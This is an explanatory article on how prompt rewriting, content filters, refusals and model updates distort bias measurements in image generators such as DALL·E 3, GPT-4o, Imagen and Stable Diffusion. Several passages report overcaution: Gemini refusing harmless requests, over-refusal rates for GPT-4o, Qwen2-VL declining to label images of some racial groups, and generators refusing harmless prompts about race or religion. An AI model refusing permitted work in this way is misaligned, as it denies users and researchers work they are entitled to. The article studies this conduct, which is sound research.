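The score combines accuracy on several sub-tasks that OpenAI considers representative of ideal rewriting. Tuning the instructions raised it by 3.2 points, while the best set-up raised it by 16.3. OpenAI deployed the tuned instructions without a second model because of trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. This was a defensible choice because a second rewriting step takes time, but users got only about a fifth of the best measured improvement. OpenAI also warns that the scores are only meaningful relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean the system handled 64% of requests well.

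The bigger problem is that the score is based on rewritten prompts, not pictures, so it misses effects that appear only in the images. OpenAI's own examples include two such effects. In one, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and gave a race only for the guitarist. When he was "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but when he was "African", her appearance didn't follow his. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him.

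Rewriting prompts could also add people where none belonged, which OpenAI called "over-grounding". A prompt about tiny potato kings, once rewritten, included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. A count of the people in the picture would record this as added diversity. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which examines demographic bias in generated objects, warns that changing the prompt can reduce differences between groups while pushing a model towards a new fixed default, so the pictures don't become more varied.

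OpenAI described the people in DALL·E 3's images from the early trial as mostly female, but in its 2025 tests the same generator produced images of mostly men. Both results can be true because the trial used whatever people asked for, while the later test used prompts like "a doctor", and OpenAI changed the instructions for rewriting prompts in between. Without separate results for each component, an outsider can't tell how much of the reversal came from the prompts and how much from the product.

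OpenAI noted that ChatGPT and the API, the interface developers' programs use to access a model, sometimes had different mitigations and could produce different results. A researcher who tested DALL·E 3 through the API was therefore not necessarily measuring what ChatGPT users saw.

Microsoft also sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a language model rewrote every request there, partly to make the images more diverse, and developers couldn't turn this off. The same prompt could be rewritten differently each time, so results varied randomly because of both the rewriting and the image generation. Fixing the image model's seed would have controlled only the variation from image generation.

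### When the correction is wrong

A correction checked mainly on open prompts can fail on other prompts, as Google's experience with Gemini shows. In February 2024, three weeks after adding pictures of people to the Gemini app, Google suspended the feature because some of the images were historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) explained for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

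Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described the app as a separate product from the company's underlying models, including Imagen 2, which generated the pictures. Tests of Imagen 2 alone would therefore probably have missed at least part of the problem. But Raghavan didn't specify whether the tuning affected the rewriting, the image model or both, so it's unclear even from the company's public account which component failed.

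Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the same trade-off in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 756 cases, each a group of people who took part in a historical event, and used Wikipedia to determine which races or genders were present and which formed the majority. They had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion generate pictures of each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups".

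With that phrase, DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 65% to 57%, and its accuracy about the majority group fell from 77% to 72%. The second drop is worse than it sounds because the measure checks all seven racial categories, so a picture with the wrong majority group still gets five right and scores 71%.

The 65% figure may not describe the image model alone, either. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's API with its default settings, which may have rewritten their prompts before they reached the model. Even without the added phrase, DALL·E 3's pictures showed more racial groups than the historical record supported. Automatic rewriting could explain this, but so could classifier errors, since one mislabelled face is enough to add a group.

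The study also tested a remedy in which a language model used relevant facts from Wikipedia to write more specific instructions for the image model. Accuracy about the racial groups present rose to 69%, higher than without any request for diversity. So a correction doesn't have to make historical pictures less accurate, if the system can recognize when a request is about history and find the facts.

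OpenAI's 2025 test for ahistorical output covers a similar topic. DALL·E 3 scored 92% on it and GPT-4o scored 97%. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning GPT-4o's score is already too high for the test to show much further progress.

A generator that drew white men for every prompt would get "the founding fathers" right every time, so the score is only informative alongside results for open prompts. GPT-4o also drew more varied people than DALL·E 3 on open prompts, which is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't just reduce one error by increasing the other. But the company doesn't give the number of prompts, and some of the remaining 3% may be labelling mistakes. One of its example prompts is "A stereotypical Indian person", which a generator gets right by reproducing a stereotype.

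The test also leaves out harder cases because it uses only subjects that OpenAI considers uniform. A picture of Union soldiers in the American Civil War should show mostly white men and some Black men. A system that always adds variety would get this wrong, and so would one that always draws historical groups as uniform. Wan and colleagues' benchmark is better suited to such cases because it scores the majority group separately from the other groups present.

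### Which rewritten prompts can developers see?

Developers can now inspect some of the prompt rewriting, depending on which API they use. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the Image API takes a prompt for an image model that the developer names, while the Responses API goes through a chat model that can use image generation as a tool.

When an image is requested through OpenAI's Responses API, the chat model automatically revises the prompt, and the API returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". In OpenAI's example, the request is for a cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the revision adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. A tester who requested a picture of a doctor could check this field to see whether the model had added a gender or race.

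According to OpenAI's *Images* reference page, the Image API doesn't return this field for current models. Rewriting may still take place, but developers can't read it.

Even so, a tester could compare the two routes. They could send "a doctor" a hundred times through the Responses API and count how many revised prompts specify a woman or a man, which gives w and m in the formula above. Sending the same words to the same image model through the Image API would estimate d, as long as there is no hidden rewriting. If the revised prompts rarely specified a gender but the Responses API still produced many more women than the Image API, other added details would be a likely cause. The results might not apply to ChatGPT, which can have different instructions and has more information about its users.

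Developers could once run an even cleaner test on Google's Imagen models by comparing the same model with and without prompt rewriting. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter was on by default, but developers could turn it off. Google returned the rewritten text only when the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so developers could not see the changes to longer prompts. cljdoc, a site that hosts documentation for software libraries, reports that Google discontinued these Imagen endpoints on 30 June 2026. OpenAI had retired DALL·E 3 in May, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests of that system either.

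### Testing the model and testing the product

Testing a downloadable model on its own lets researchers change one part, keep everything else fixed and have others repeat the experiment. Park and colleagues, for example, tested eight models on 1,024 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt and fixed seeds. Their bias score runs from 0 for an even spread across groups to 1 for the greatest possible skew. The four models that used a language model to interpret prompts were more biased on average than the four that didn't. But the models also differ in other ways, such as size, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

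Removing only the system prompt is a much better test. This lowered the average bias score from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, though the gender score for SANA1.5 rose slightly. Almost all of the skew remained. Park and colleagues describe the influence of system prompts as strong, which fits their analysis of the decoded text better than the image results.

Replacing the system prompt with a fixed instruction to be fair increased bias on prompts that only named a job, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA1.5. Instructions that a language model wrote separately for each prompt reduced the scores to 0.804 and 0.746. A company could therefore make its product's images more biased by adding a general fairness instruction, and an outside tester would have no way to trace the increase to that instruction.

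Test results for an image model are useful to everyone who builds on it, but they don't show what any one product will produce, because products that use the same model can rewrite prompts differently. A test of DALL·E 2 alone would probably have missed the 2022 correction, and a test of Imagen 2 alone could have missed the historical errors in Gemini. Testers have to test ChatGPT itself to learn what its users see, and they need access to its parts to explain why.

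Companies have that access, and OpenAI already reports some results by component for harmful content. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, checks on the prompt caught 77% of the pictures that broke OpenAI's rules, checks on the image caught 87%, and the two together caught 96%. OpenAI published no such breakdown for demographic bias. A similar breakdown for bias would need three counts for the same set of requests: how often the rewritten prompts specify a woman, how often the image model draws a woman from the original prompts, and how many women appear in the pictures that reach users.

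## What do filters and refusals do to a bias score?

A count of the people in a product's pictures covers only the requests that produced a picture. The chat model may decline a request, a check on the prompt may stop it, or an output filter may block the finished image. If these steps stop pictures of women more often than pictures of men, the measured share of women falls even though the image model has not changed.

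### Counting the survivors

The share that a tester observes is

observed share = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where s is the share of women the model draws, a is the fraction of its pictures of women that pass every check, and b is the same fraction for men. Suppose the model draws 500 women and 500 men, and the checks pass 80% of the women and 95% of the men. The tester sees 400 women and 475 men, so the observed share of women is 45.7%.

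The filter's effect on the share of women depends only on the ratio of a to b. A filter that blocked half of all pictures, whoever they showed, would leave the share at 50%. An uneven filter can improve a score. If the model drew 60% women, the same uneven pass rates would give 55.8%, and the product would look more balanced because it blocked pictures of women more often.

Testers rarely know a and b, but they can count the requests that failed, and this limits how far the full share can be from the observed one. Suppose 100 requests produce 80 pictures, of which 24 (30%) show women. If the 20 missing pictures would all have shown men, the full share of women is 24%. If they would all have shown women, it is 44%. In general,

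lowest possible share = (1 − r) × observed share

highest possible share = lowest possible share + r

where r is the fraction of requests without a picture. The distance between the two limits is always r, so the limits are tight when refusals are rare and nearly useless when they are common.

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker flagged 36 of 4,614 generated images, or 0.8%. Many of the flagged images came from captions about women. It is unclear from the study whether the model generated more explicit images of women or the checker was more likely to flag images of them. Removing 0.8% of the images has little effect on a count of men and women, since it changes each group's share by less than one percentage point.

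At the other extreme, DALL·E 3 returned pictures for only 33.5% of the "People" requests in *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of how well generators depict different cultures. It returned pictures for over 94% of the requests about food and architecture, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did so for 98.8% of the "People" requests. If half of the people in the pictures DALL·E 3 returned were women, the share of women could have been anywhere from 17% to 83% had every request produced a picture.

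### Filters on the training data

The best-documented case of an uneven filter comes from an earlier stage, the preparation of training data. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training set. To check that the filters worked, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an older generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered images and one on the filtered images. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit content, as intended. Unexpectedly, it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy tended to produce more men than women.

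OpenAI then looked for the cause in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in more sexualized contexts, and that the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI had also set the classifiers to catch nearly all the images they were meant to remove, so they discarded about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

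By the same survivor formula, pass rates of 86% for women and 94% for men would turn an even split in the training data into 47.8% women. That shift is much smaller than the one OpenAI saw in its pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed an unusual number of women from business scenes, or the model may have exaggerated a modest change in its data, but the word counts aren't enough to tell which.

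To correct for this, OpenAI gave more weight during training to the kinds of images that the filter had removed most often. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from an evenly split set of photos. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. In the real data, a classifier estimated whether each image was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered set. An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set got a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. The method was only meant to undo the effects of filtering, and the reweighted model behaved more like the unfiltered one, so it still favoured male chief executives.

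When OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3, it added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images. The company doesn't give figures for how much this changed bias.

A filter on training data changes s, the share of women in the pictures the model draws. Any test of the model will detect the effect, and the filter doesn't remove any of the model's pictures. An output filter changes a and b instead, so its effect appears only in tests of the whole product. Loosening the training-data filter can also give the output filter more to block, because a model trained on more sexual images can probably draw more of them.

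### Do output filters block women more often?

Several studies have tested "not safe for work" (NSFW) image classifiers, the kind that output filters use. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three common ones and found that they wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men, even when the images showed everyday activities. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found the same tendency in two of three classifiers tested on artworks.

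Leu and colleagues also found more mistakes for people with lighter skin and for younger people. A filter with all of these tendencies would make the people in a product's pictures more male, less white and older than those in the model's own output, and the change in race could be mistaken for an improvement.

Newer filters may behave differently. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared older NSFW classifiers with vision-language models that judge an image and explain their decision in words. The models differed in how strict they were and in the direction of the gender gap, and two were stricter with images of men. This result is more relevant to current products, since the output check that OpenAI described for GPT-4o in 2025 uses a reasoning model that can interpret images. We therefore can't assume that ChatGPT's filter removes more images of women just because older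 classifiers did.

OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 gives some idea of how often a filter can be wrong. On one internal test set, the first version of its classifier for "racy" images, meaning those with nudity or sexual content, wrongly flagged 22.3% of the acceptable images, and the final version 10.4%. The formula requires separate error rates for women and men, which OpenAI doesn't report.

The filter may also have inherited some bias from its training labels. OpenAI cleaned them with a Microsoft image-analysis service, and a 2023 investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website reported that a Microsoft algorithm was 90% confident that a photo of a pregnant belly was "sexually suggestive in nature". This bias may not have carried over to DALL·E 3, because OpenAI didn't rely on the service's yes-or-no classifications. It chose its own cut-off after having people check 1,024 images.

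A tester can also lose pictures after receiving them, if the model that labels them refuses to answer. In *VISTA* (2026), a test of six vision-language models, Qwen2-VL refused to answer questions about 50.8% of the images of Asian people and 35.4% of those of Black people, usually replying that one shouldn't judge people by their appearance. If a tester used this model to label equal numbers of images of Asian and Black people and dropped the refusals, 43% of the remaining images would show Asian people and 57% would show Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused even more often, but the other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time, so a tester can avoid this problem by choosing one of them.

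### Requests that never become pictures

Smith and colleagues call it "censorship bias" when filters suppress certain identities or cultural markers. In their example, which involves disability, a user asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder, and the system replied that the request might violate its content policy. One case doesn't show how common the problem is, but some recent studies have measured refusals for other groups.

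Dai and colleagues sent the open prompts from their benchmark to Google's Nano Banana 2, which returned no picture for 21.2% of requests. The refusals were concentrated in prompts about race (44.0%), religion (29.9%) and professions (19.0%). Judging by the number of prompts of each type, the other eight types, which include gender, disability and nationality, must have averaged about 7%. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the same requests.

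These prompts were harmless, but some were strange. One that failed on all three attempts was "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". Another was about a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order" and named no demographic group. Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to the combination of a demographic noun with a request for description. It's also possible that Nano Banana 2 treated some of these prompts as requests for text, since it sometimes answered in words when the team tried it in the chat interface. Either way, the picture is missing from the count, but only a safety refusal would be evidence of censorship bias.

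In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) also found that refusals varied with the country in the prompt. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, including 20 about politics, and adapted them to 31 combinations of language and place. DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 disproportionately refused political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places, while Imagen 4 produced a picture for every prompt. DALL·E 3 was missing pictures for only 1.7% of prompts across the whole benchmark, but that overall rate does not show how unevenly its refusals were distributed.

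*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) looked at requests to transform an existing picture of a person. GPT's refusal rates differed between identity combinations that included "gay" and those that included "straight". GPT also sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request in five identical trials. Gemini refused less often and was more predictable.

The evidence on disability is thinner and comes mostly from text. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, found that the models often protected large racial and religious groups better than disabled people, but also refused some harmless prompts about prominent groups. It warns that raw refusal rates can mislead, because some groups appear more often in a benchmark's toxic prompts and others in its harmless ones. The figures for Nano Banana 2 call for the same caution, since the race and profession prompts describe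 different scenes. A fair comparison would keep the scene the same and change only the group, as *Physiognomy Revisited* does with "gay" and "straight".

### Blocked pictures that come back changed

When a generator refuses a prompt, many testers try again. Urman and colleagues retried each refused prompt up to five times before recording it as blocked. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of refusal, six attempts will produce a picture 98% of the time. The benchmark then has very few missing images, even though half of the users who tried that prompt once would have received nothing.

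Retrying also doesn't undo the effect of an uneven output filter. In the example with pass rates of 80% and 95%, a tester who repeats every blocked request will eventually get a full set of 1,000 pictures, of which about 457 show women. The share is still 45.7%, but no pictures seem to be missing, so a tester who calculated the limits would wrongly conclude that the share was exact. Recording the result of each first attempt avoids this error.

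DALL·E 3 did something similar inside the product. When its classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system sent the prompt back to the image model with a special marker. The model then drew a new picture while the classifier steered it away from racy content, which OpenAI calls classifier guidance. The user saw only the new picture, with no sign that the system had rejected an earlier one.

The effect on a gender count depends on who appears in the replacements. Suppose again that the filter flags 100 of 500 women and 25 of 500 men, and that all 125 replacements pass.

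| Replacements show | Women in the final 1,000 | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| The same gender as the blocked picture | 500 | 50% |
| Only men | 400 | 40% |
| Only women | 525 | 52.5% |

If the gender stays the same, the count of men and women is correct, but it doesn't show that the system has redrawn 20% of the women and 5% of the men, perhaps with different clothes, poses or framing. OpenAI noticed that ordinary prompts sometimes led to suggestive pictures, and that the problem was most noticeable with women. One example describes Sarah looking shocked, with her mouth open and her arms folded. The company reports that suggestive results fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to provoke them. It doesn't say how often the system had to redraw a picture, or whom the replacements showed.

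Limited evidence suggests that steering a model away from inappropriate content can change who appears in its images. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM; Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 generators. The Safe Stable Diffusion family, which has built-in guidance away from such content, was among the least gender-biased. The team suggests that suppressing sexual content may be the reason, but did not test this directly. They also computed the gender score from only 8 images per prompt.

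OpenAI describes blocking flagged images from GPT-4o's image generator but does not mention redrawing them. Blocking is worse than redrawing for a user with a harmless request, but better for a tester, who can at least count the missing images.

### Refusal rates depend on the test prompts

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o show how much a refusal rate depends on what people ask for. The company measured over-refusal, the refusal of requests that its own rules allow, on three sets of requests. Human red-teamers, who try to provoke unsafe output, wrote the first set. Software generated similar requests for the second, and the third imitated real-world use. OpenAI tested each set with the prompt and output checks alone, then with the chat model's refusals added.

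| Source of requests | Over-refusal with prompt and output checks | Over-refusal with chat refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The full set of checks avoided unnecessary refusals in 85.6% of the human red-team cases and 99.3% of the realistic ones. The chat model caused more than half of the unnecessary refusals on the human red-teamers' requests and about two fifths of those on the automated requests, so a test that bypassed it would miss many of them.

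Filters can be ignored when few requests fail. GPT-4o's pictures of single people showed 21% women. If requests like "a doctor" failed as rarely as OpenAI's realistic ones, the share with the missing pictures included would be between 20.9% and 21.6%. Filters could turn an even split into 21% only if pictures of women passed about a quarter as often as pictures of men, and everyone would notice that many refusals. The skew in GPT-4o's occupational pictures must therefore come almost entirely from something other than blocked images.

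The figures date from March 2025. OpenAI says the checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5 share their foundations with the previous version's but add safeguards, so current over-refusal rates could be higher or lower.

The design of the filter also affects which pictures are missing. *OVERT* (2025) presents 4,600 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and reports how often five generators refused prompts from a smaller version of the set. FLUX1.1-Pro, which has a separate program to check finished images for NSFW content, tended to reject harmless prompts in the NSFW categories. DALL·E 3, which also used a language model to check the text, over-refused only mildly. Across the models, over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.898 with safety (1 would mean identical orderings), so safer generators tend to have more gaps in their results. When a tester compares the bias of a cautious product with that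 of a permissive one, the averages may cover quite different prompts.

### How should a benchmark score a refusal?

The simplest option is to drop refusals and calculate the shares from the rest. OpenAI did this in its 2025 bias tests. The chat model sometimes didn't call DALL·E 3's image tool, so the company rescaled its figures to add up to 100%. It doesn't say how many requests it lost this way. If it lost 10%, the 14% share of women reported for DALL·E 3 could be anywhere from 12.6% to 22.6% of the full set. The rescaling also seems incomplete, because the reported shares for DALL·E 3's group pictures, 61% men and 35% women, add up to only 96%.

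When DALL·E 2's API rejected a request or Stable Diffusion blacked out an image, HEIM counted this toward toxicity, its measure of inappropriate content, and not toward bias. This makes some sense for prompts chosen to provoke such content, since a blocked image suggests that the model could have produced something bad. But HEIM also counts a mistaken block of a harmless picture as toxicity. Blacked-out images can also distort the bias score if they remain among the 8 pictures for a prompt, because HEIM's labelling program, CLIP, labels every image "male" or "female" and would assign a gender even to a black square.

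Dai and colleagues recommend reporting refusals for each type of bias next to the score, and not filling in missing results with guesses. If a generator declines 20% or more of the race or religion prompts, they would compare it with others only on the prompts it answers. This is much better than dropping refusals without reporting them, though their own results show that the ranking can still be uncertain. On their scale from 0 to 5, where higher means more stereotyped, Nano Banana 2 scored lowest of four generators at 3.16, followed by Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22, and GPT Image 2 scored highest at 3.49.

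Nano Banana 2's average covers only 78.8% of its requests. The average would have been 2.49 if all the missing pictures had scored 0 and 3.55 if they had all scored 5, so the model could rank anywhere from first to last. Last place is unlikely, because the missing pictures would have needed to average nearly 4.7. But the model would have placed behind Stable Diffusion 3 if they had averaged just above 3.4, which is quite plausible for the race and religion prompts it tended to refuse.

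Counting refusals as failures works well when the prompt has a right answer. A user who asks for a woman mover has not received what they asked for if they get no picture or a picture of a man. For an open prompt such as "a doctor", counting a missing picture as a failure to show a woman would be arbitrary, because a missing picture has no gender. In the earlier example with 100 requests, the clearest way to report the result is 24% women, 56% men and 20% no picture. Readers can then calculate the 30% share of women among the surviving pictures, or the limits of 24% and 44%.

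## How long does a bias result stay valid?

A result such as "24% women, 56% men and 20% no picture" describes a product on the day somebody tested it. For a downloadable model, the result holds as long as people use the same file with the same settings, and anyone can repeat the test. For ChatGPT, it may hold for a few months or a few days, because OpenAI can replace the model or change the software around it at any time.

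### What can change between two tests

Suppose an auditor finds 21% women in a product's pictures one year and 27% the next. The company may have installed a new model, or it may have changed a filter or a rewriting instruction without renaming the product. The auditor may also have used a different program to label the pictures.

A new model is the easiest change to notice because companies usually announce it, but the product's name can stay the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4o's image generator replaced DALL·E as the default for all users in March 2025. Image results "for ChatGPT" from February and April of that year therefore concern different models.

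Changes to filters and instructions are much harder to see. OpenAI announced its 2022 correction to DALL·E 2, but says of more recent changes only that it has "continuously improved" its safety classifiers and policies since the GPT-4o launch. Outsiders can detect these changes by their effects, such as more refusals, different revised prompts or a shift in who appears in the images, but as with any test of a whole product, they can't identify the cause from the effects.

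A single release can also behave differently on the same day, depending on its mode. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to break its rules, 22.0% of the pictures broke them in standard mode and 6.7% in thinking mode, before any blocking. The thinking model tries to turn such requests into harmless ones. An auditor who doesn't record the mode may be unable to repeat the test.

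Auditors can fully check the effect of only one change, a change to their own labelling program, and only if they have kept the old pictures. For example, the old program might have labelled 21% of the people in last year's pictures as women, and the new program might label 27% that way in this year's. If the new program gives 25% for last year's pictures, then four of the six points come from the program and two from the product.

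Keeping the old program doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its accuracy depends on the pictures. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with a different kind of tool, a detector of AI-generated images. The detector was trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was 98.4% accurate on them, but only 36.7% accurate on pictures that Stable Diffusion XL made from the same prompts. Gender classifiers probably don't fail this badly, since they rely on faces rather than the traces a particular generator leaves, but an auditor still needs to check a sample by hand for every version.

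### Releases and audits

OpenAI released new image models for ChatGPT in March 2025, December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. The last two gaps were about four and five months, and audits often take longer than that.

For *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues chose three leading systems early that year, including DALL·E 2, and posted their first results on 20 March. They finished revising the paper in November, a month after OpenAI published its account of DALL·E 3. The first version took under three months, which is fast. If an equally fast audit had started the day Images 2.0 came out, its results would have described the current product for about two months before Images 2.5 replaced it.

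Other studies were further behind the current models. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which includes a small test of GPT-Image-1, appeared in September 2026. OpenAI had already released versions 1.5 and 2.0 by then, and it released 2.5 that same month. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) reported results for DALL·E 3 about six months after it stopped being ChatGPT's standard image generator.

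Hammad and Sowah's results also contradict OpenAI's. They found that DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for most of the prompts they tried, including a set of data scientists who were all women, whereas OpenAI reported 86% men for the same model. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before the model received them, and they suggest that this explains the difference. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different prompts. Whatever the cause, readers can't tell from the name "DALL·E 3" alone which result to expect.

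In March 2025, OpenAI published tables comparing two generations of a commercial product, DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, on the same prompts. To extend the comparison to Images 2.5, an outsider would need the prompts and the labelling program as well as the scores.

### Did Stable Diffusion improve?

Version comparisons are much easier for Stable Diffusion, because testers can download the old models and run them next to the new ones. Luccioni and colleagues compared versions 1.4 and 2 on portraits of people in 146 occupations, using one program that captioned the pictures and another that answered a question about the person's appearance. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, 38.0% mentioned a woman for version 1.4 and 33.5% for version 2. The question-answering program put the share of women at 37.8% and 31.1%. DALL·E 2 had a lower share than either version, at 20.0% by captions and 22.0% by question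 answering, while women made up 47% of the American workforce in these occupations on average. These systems are now outdated, but the study set a useful example by showing that two labelling programs ranked them in the same order.

Two later studies covered more versions. Wu and colleagues used ten occupations with 50 pictures each, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* used twenty occupations with 100 pictures each. The second column below shows the average share of an occupation's more common gender, converted from the score that Wu and colleagues report. The last column shows the average distance from an even split, in percentage points.

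| Stable Diffusion version | Average majority share (Wu and colleagues) | Men (*Newer Is Not Fairer*) | Distance from even split (*Newer Is Not Fairer*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91.7% | 77.0% | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 95.6% | 77.3% | 31.5 |
| XL | 99.0% | 81.0% | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | not tested | 70.1% | 29.1 |

Both studies found that the pictures became more one-sided up to version XL. Wu and colleagues found that 55% of the cooks pictured were men in version 1.5, 72% in 2.1 and 100% in XL. The same updates reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 20.9% to 11.3% on prompts likely to provoke explicit or violent content, so a developer can improve one property while another gets worse.

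Whether version 3 Medium improves on 1.5 depends on the statistic. It draws fewer men overall, mainly because it shows more women in jobs held mostly by women. But the gender split within jobs is, on average, no closer to even, and some jobs became more skewed. For example, 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier versions.

The two studies disagree sharply about nurses. Wu and colleagues found 100% women in versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports 35–41% men in the same three models. That gap is larger than the overall change between any two versions in either study. Wu and colleagues asked for a face in their prompts, while the other study used five wordings, several of which described a workplace. The studies also labelled gender differently. Wu and colleagues used two classifiers and had people settle cases where they disagreed, while *Newer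 Is Not Fairer* relied on DeepFace, with a setting that returns a label even if the program finds no face. That study's check of 50 pictures would have included only two or three nurses, so it could easily have missed a problem with how nurses were labelled.

Luo and colleagues instead find that XL and other models newer than 1.5 are relatively balanced by sex and that their imbalances are mainly racial. The study's lenient scoring formula probably explains much of the difference. Comparisons between versions are therefore convincing only within a single study, and researchers couldn't simply add a new result for version 4 to another study's table.

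An average can also stay almost constant while the stereotypes behind it change. Wu and colleagues tested ten descriptions such as "poor person" and "illegal person". The average racial skew improved slightly between versions 1.5 and XL, falling from 0.170 to 0.154 on a scale whose maximum is 0.278. But over the same updates, the majority of people shown for "illegal person" changed from Latino (90%) to Black (63%) and then to Asian (67%).

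### A time trend across 103 models

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison over time in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested 103 downloadable models dated from August 2022 to December 2024, with three pictures of each of 100 random objects. Their measures cover objects, not people's gender or race, so "bias" here means a general tendency to draw things the prompt didn't mention.

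They combine three measures. The distribution score shows how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. It's high if many different objects turn up about equally often and low if a few dominate. The mismatch compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture:

mismatch = 1 − (objects in both ÷ objects in either)

If the prompt is "a picture of an apple" and the picture shows an apple and a tree, the mismatch is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The miss rate is the fraction of pictures in which a classifier fails to recognize the requested object. The overall score is

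bias = −[ln(distribution score) + ln(1 − mismatch) + ln(1 − miss rate)]

and lower values mean less bias. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a distribution score of 11.80, a mismatch of 0.535 and a miss rate of 0.01, it comes to −1.69.

General-purpose models became less biased over the period, and photorealistic ones stayed about the same or improved slightly. Both groups averaged about −1.60. Models for art and animation had worse averages, −1.16 and −1.15, and their scores got worse over time. Much of that is intentional. The worst score in the study, 3.37, came from a model that makes Minecraft character skins, which does badly when asked for an ordinary object.

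Vice and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion improved with each significant upgrade, based on versions 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5. But in their full results, version XL scored −1.45, worse than version 1.4 at −1.64. The study also includes two uploads named Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored −1.50 and −1.44. If the two files are the same model, chance or settings can shift the score by as much as the whole improvement from 1.4 to 2.1. The study's timeline dates both uploads to 2024, although the model came out in October 2022. With 300 pictures per model, the results are believable for the broad difference between general-purpose and art models, but not for small differences between versions.

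The object trend is also weak evidence about how bias involving people changes. Between versions 1.4 and 2.1, the object score improved slightly, while Luccioni and colleagues found fewer women in version 2 than in 1.4.

### How many pictures does it take to notice a change?

GPT-4o's pictures of single people showed 21% women. Suppose a later version really draws 27%, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of independent pictures needed from each version is

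n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 is the constant for this power and false-alarm rate. Here n = 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0036, or about 790.

Twenty pictures from one prompt aren't independent, however. If the first picture of a mechanic shows a man, the next 19 probably will too. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this from 0 (the prompt makes no difference) to 1 (every picture from a prompt shows the same gender). With m pictures per prompt, the auditor has to multiply n by

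1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 10.5, so the auditor needs about 8,300 pictures from each version, spread over 416 prompts. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such clustering, about 53% of prompts would then show both genders in 20 tries, close to the 46% OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. An auditor could instead take one picture from each of 790 prompts, which requires far fewer pictures but reveals almost nothing about any single job.

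*Newer Is Not Fairer* treats its pictures as independent and gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for each model. If pictures from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 pictures per model would provide about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the margin for a claim about jobs in general would be about 6 points. The rise from 77% to 81% men is decent evidence about the twenty jobs in the study, but it doesn't establish that version XL is worse across all jobs.

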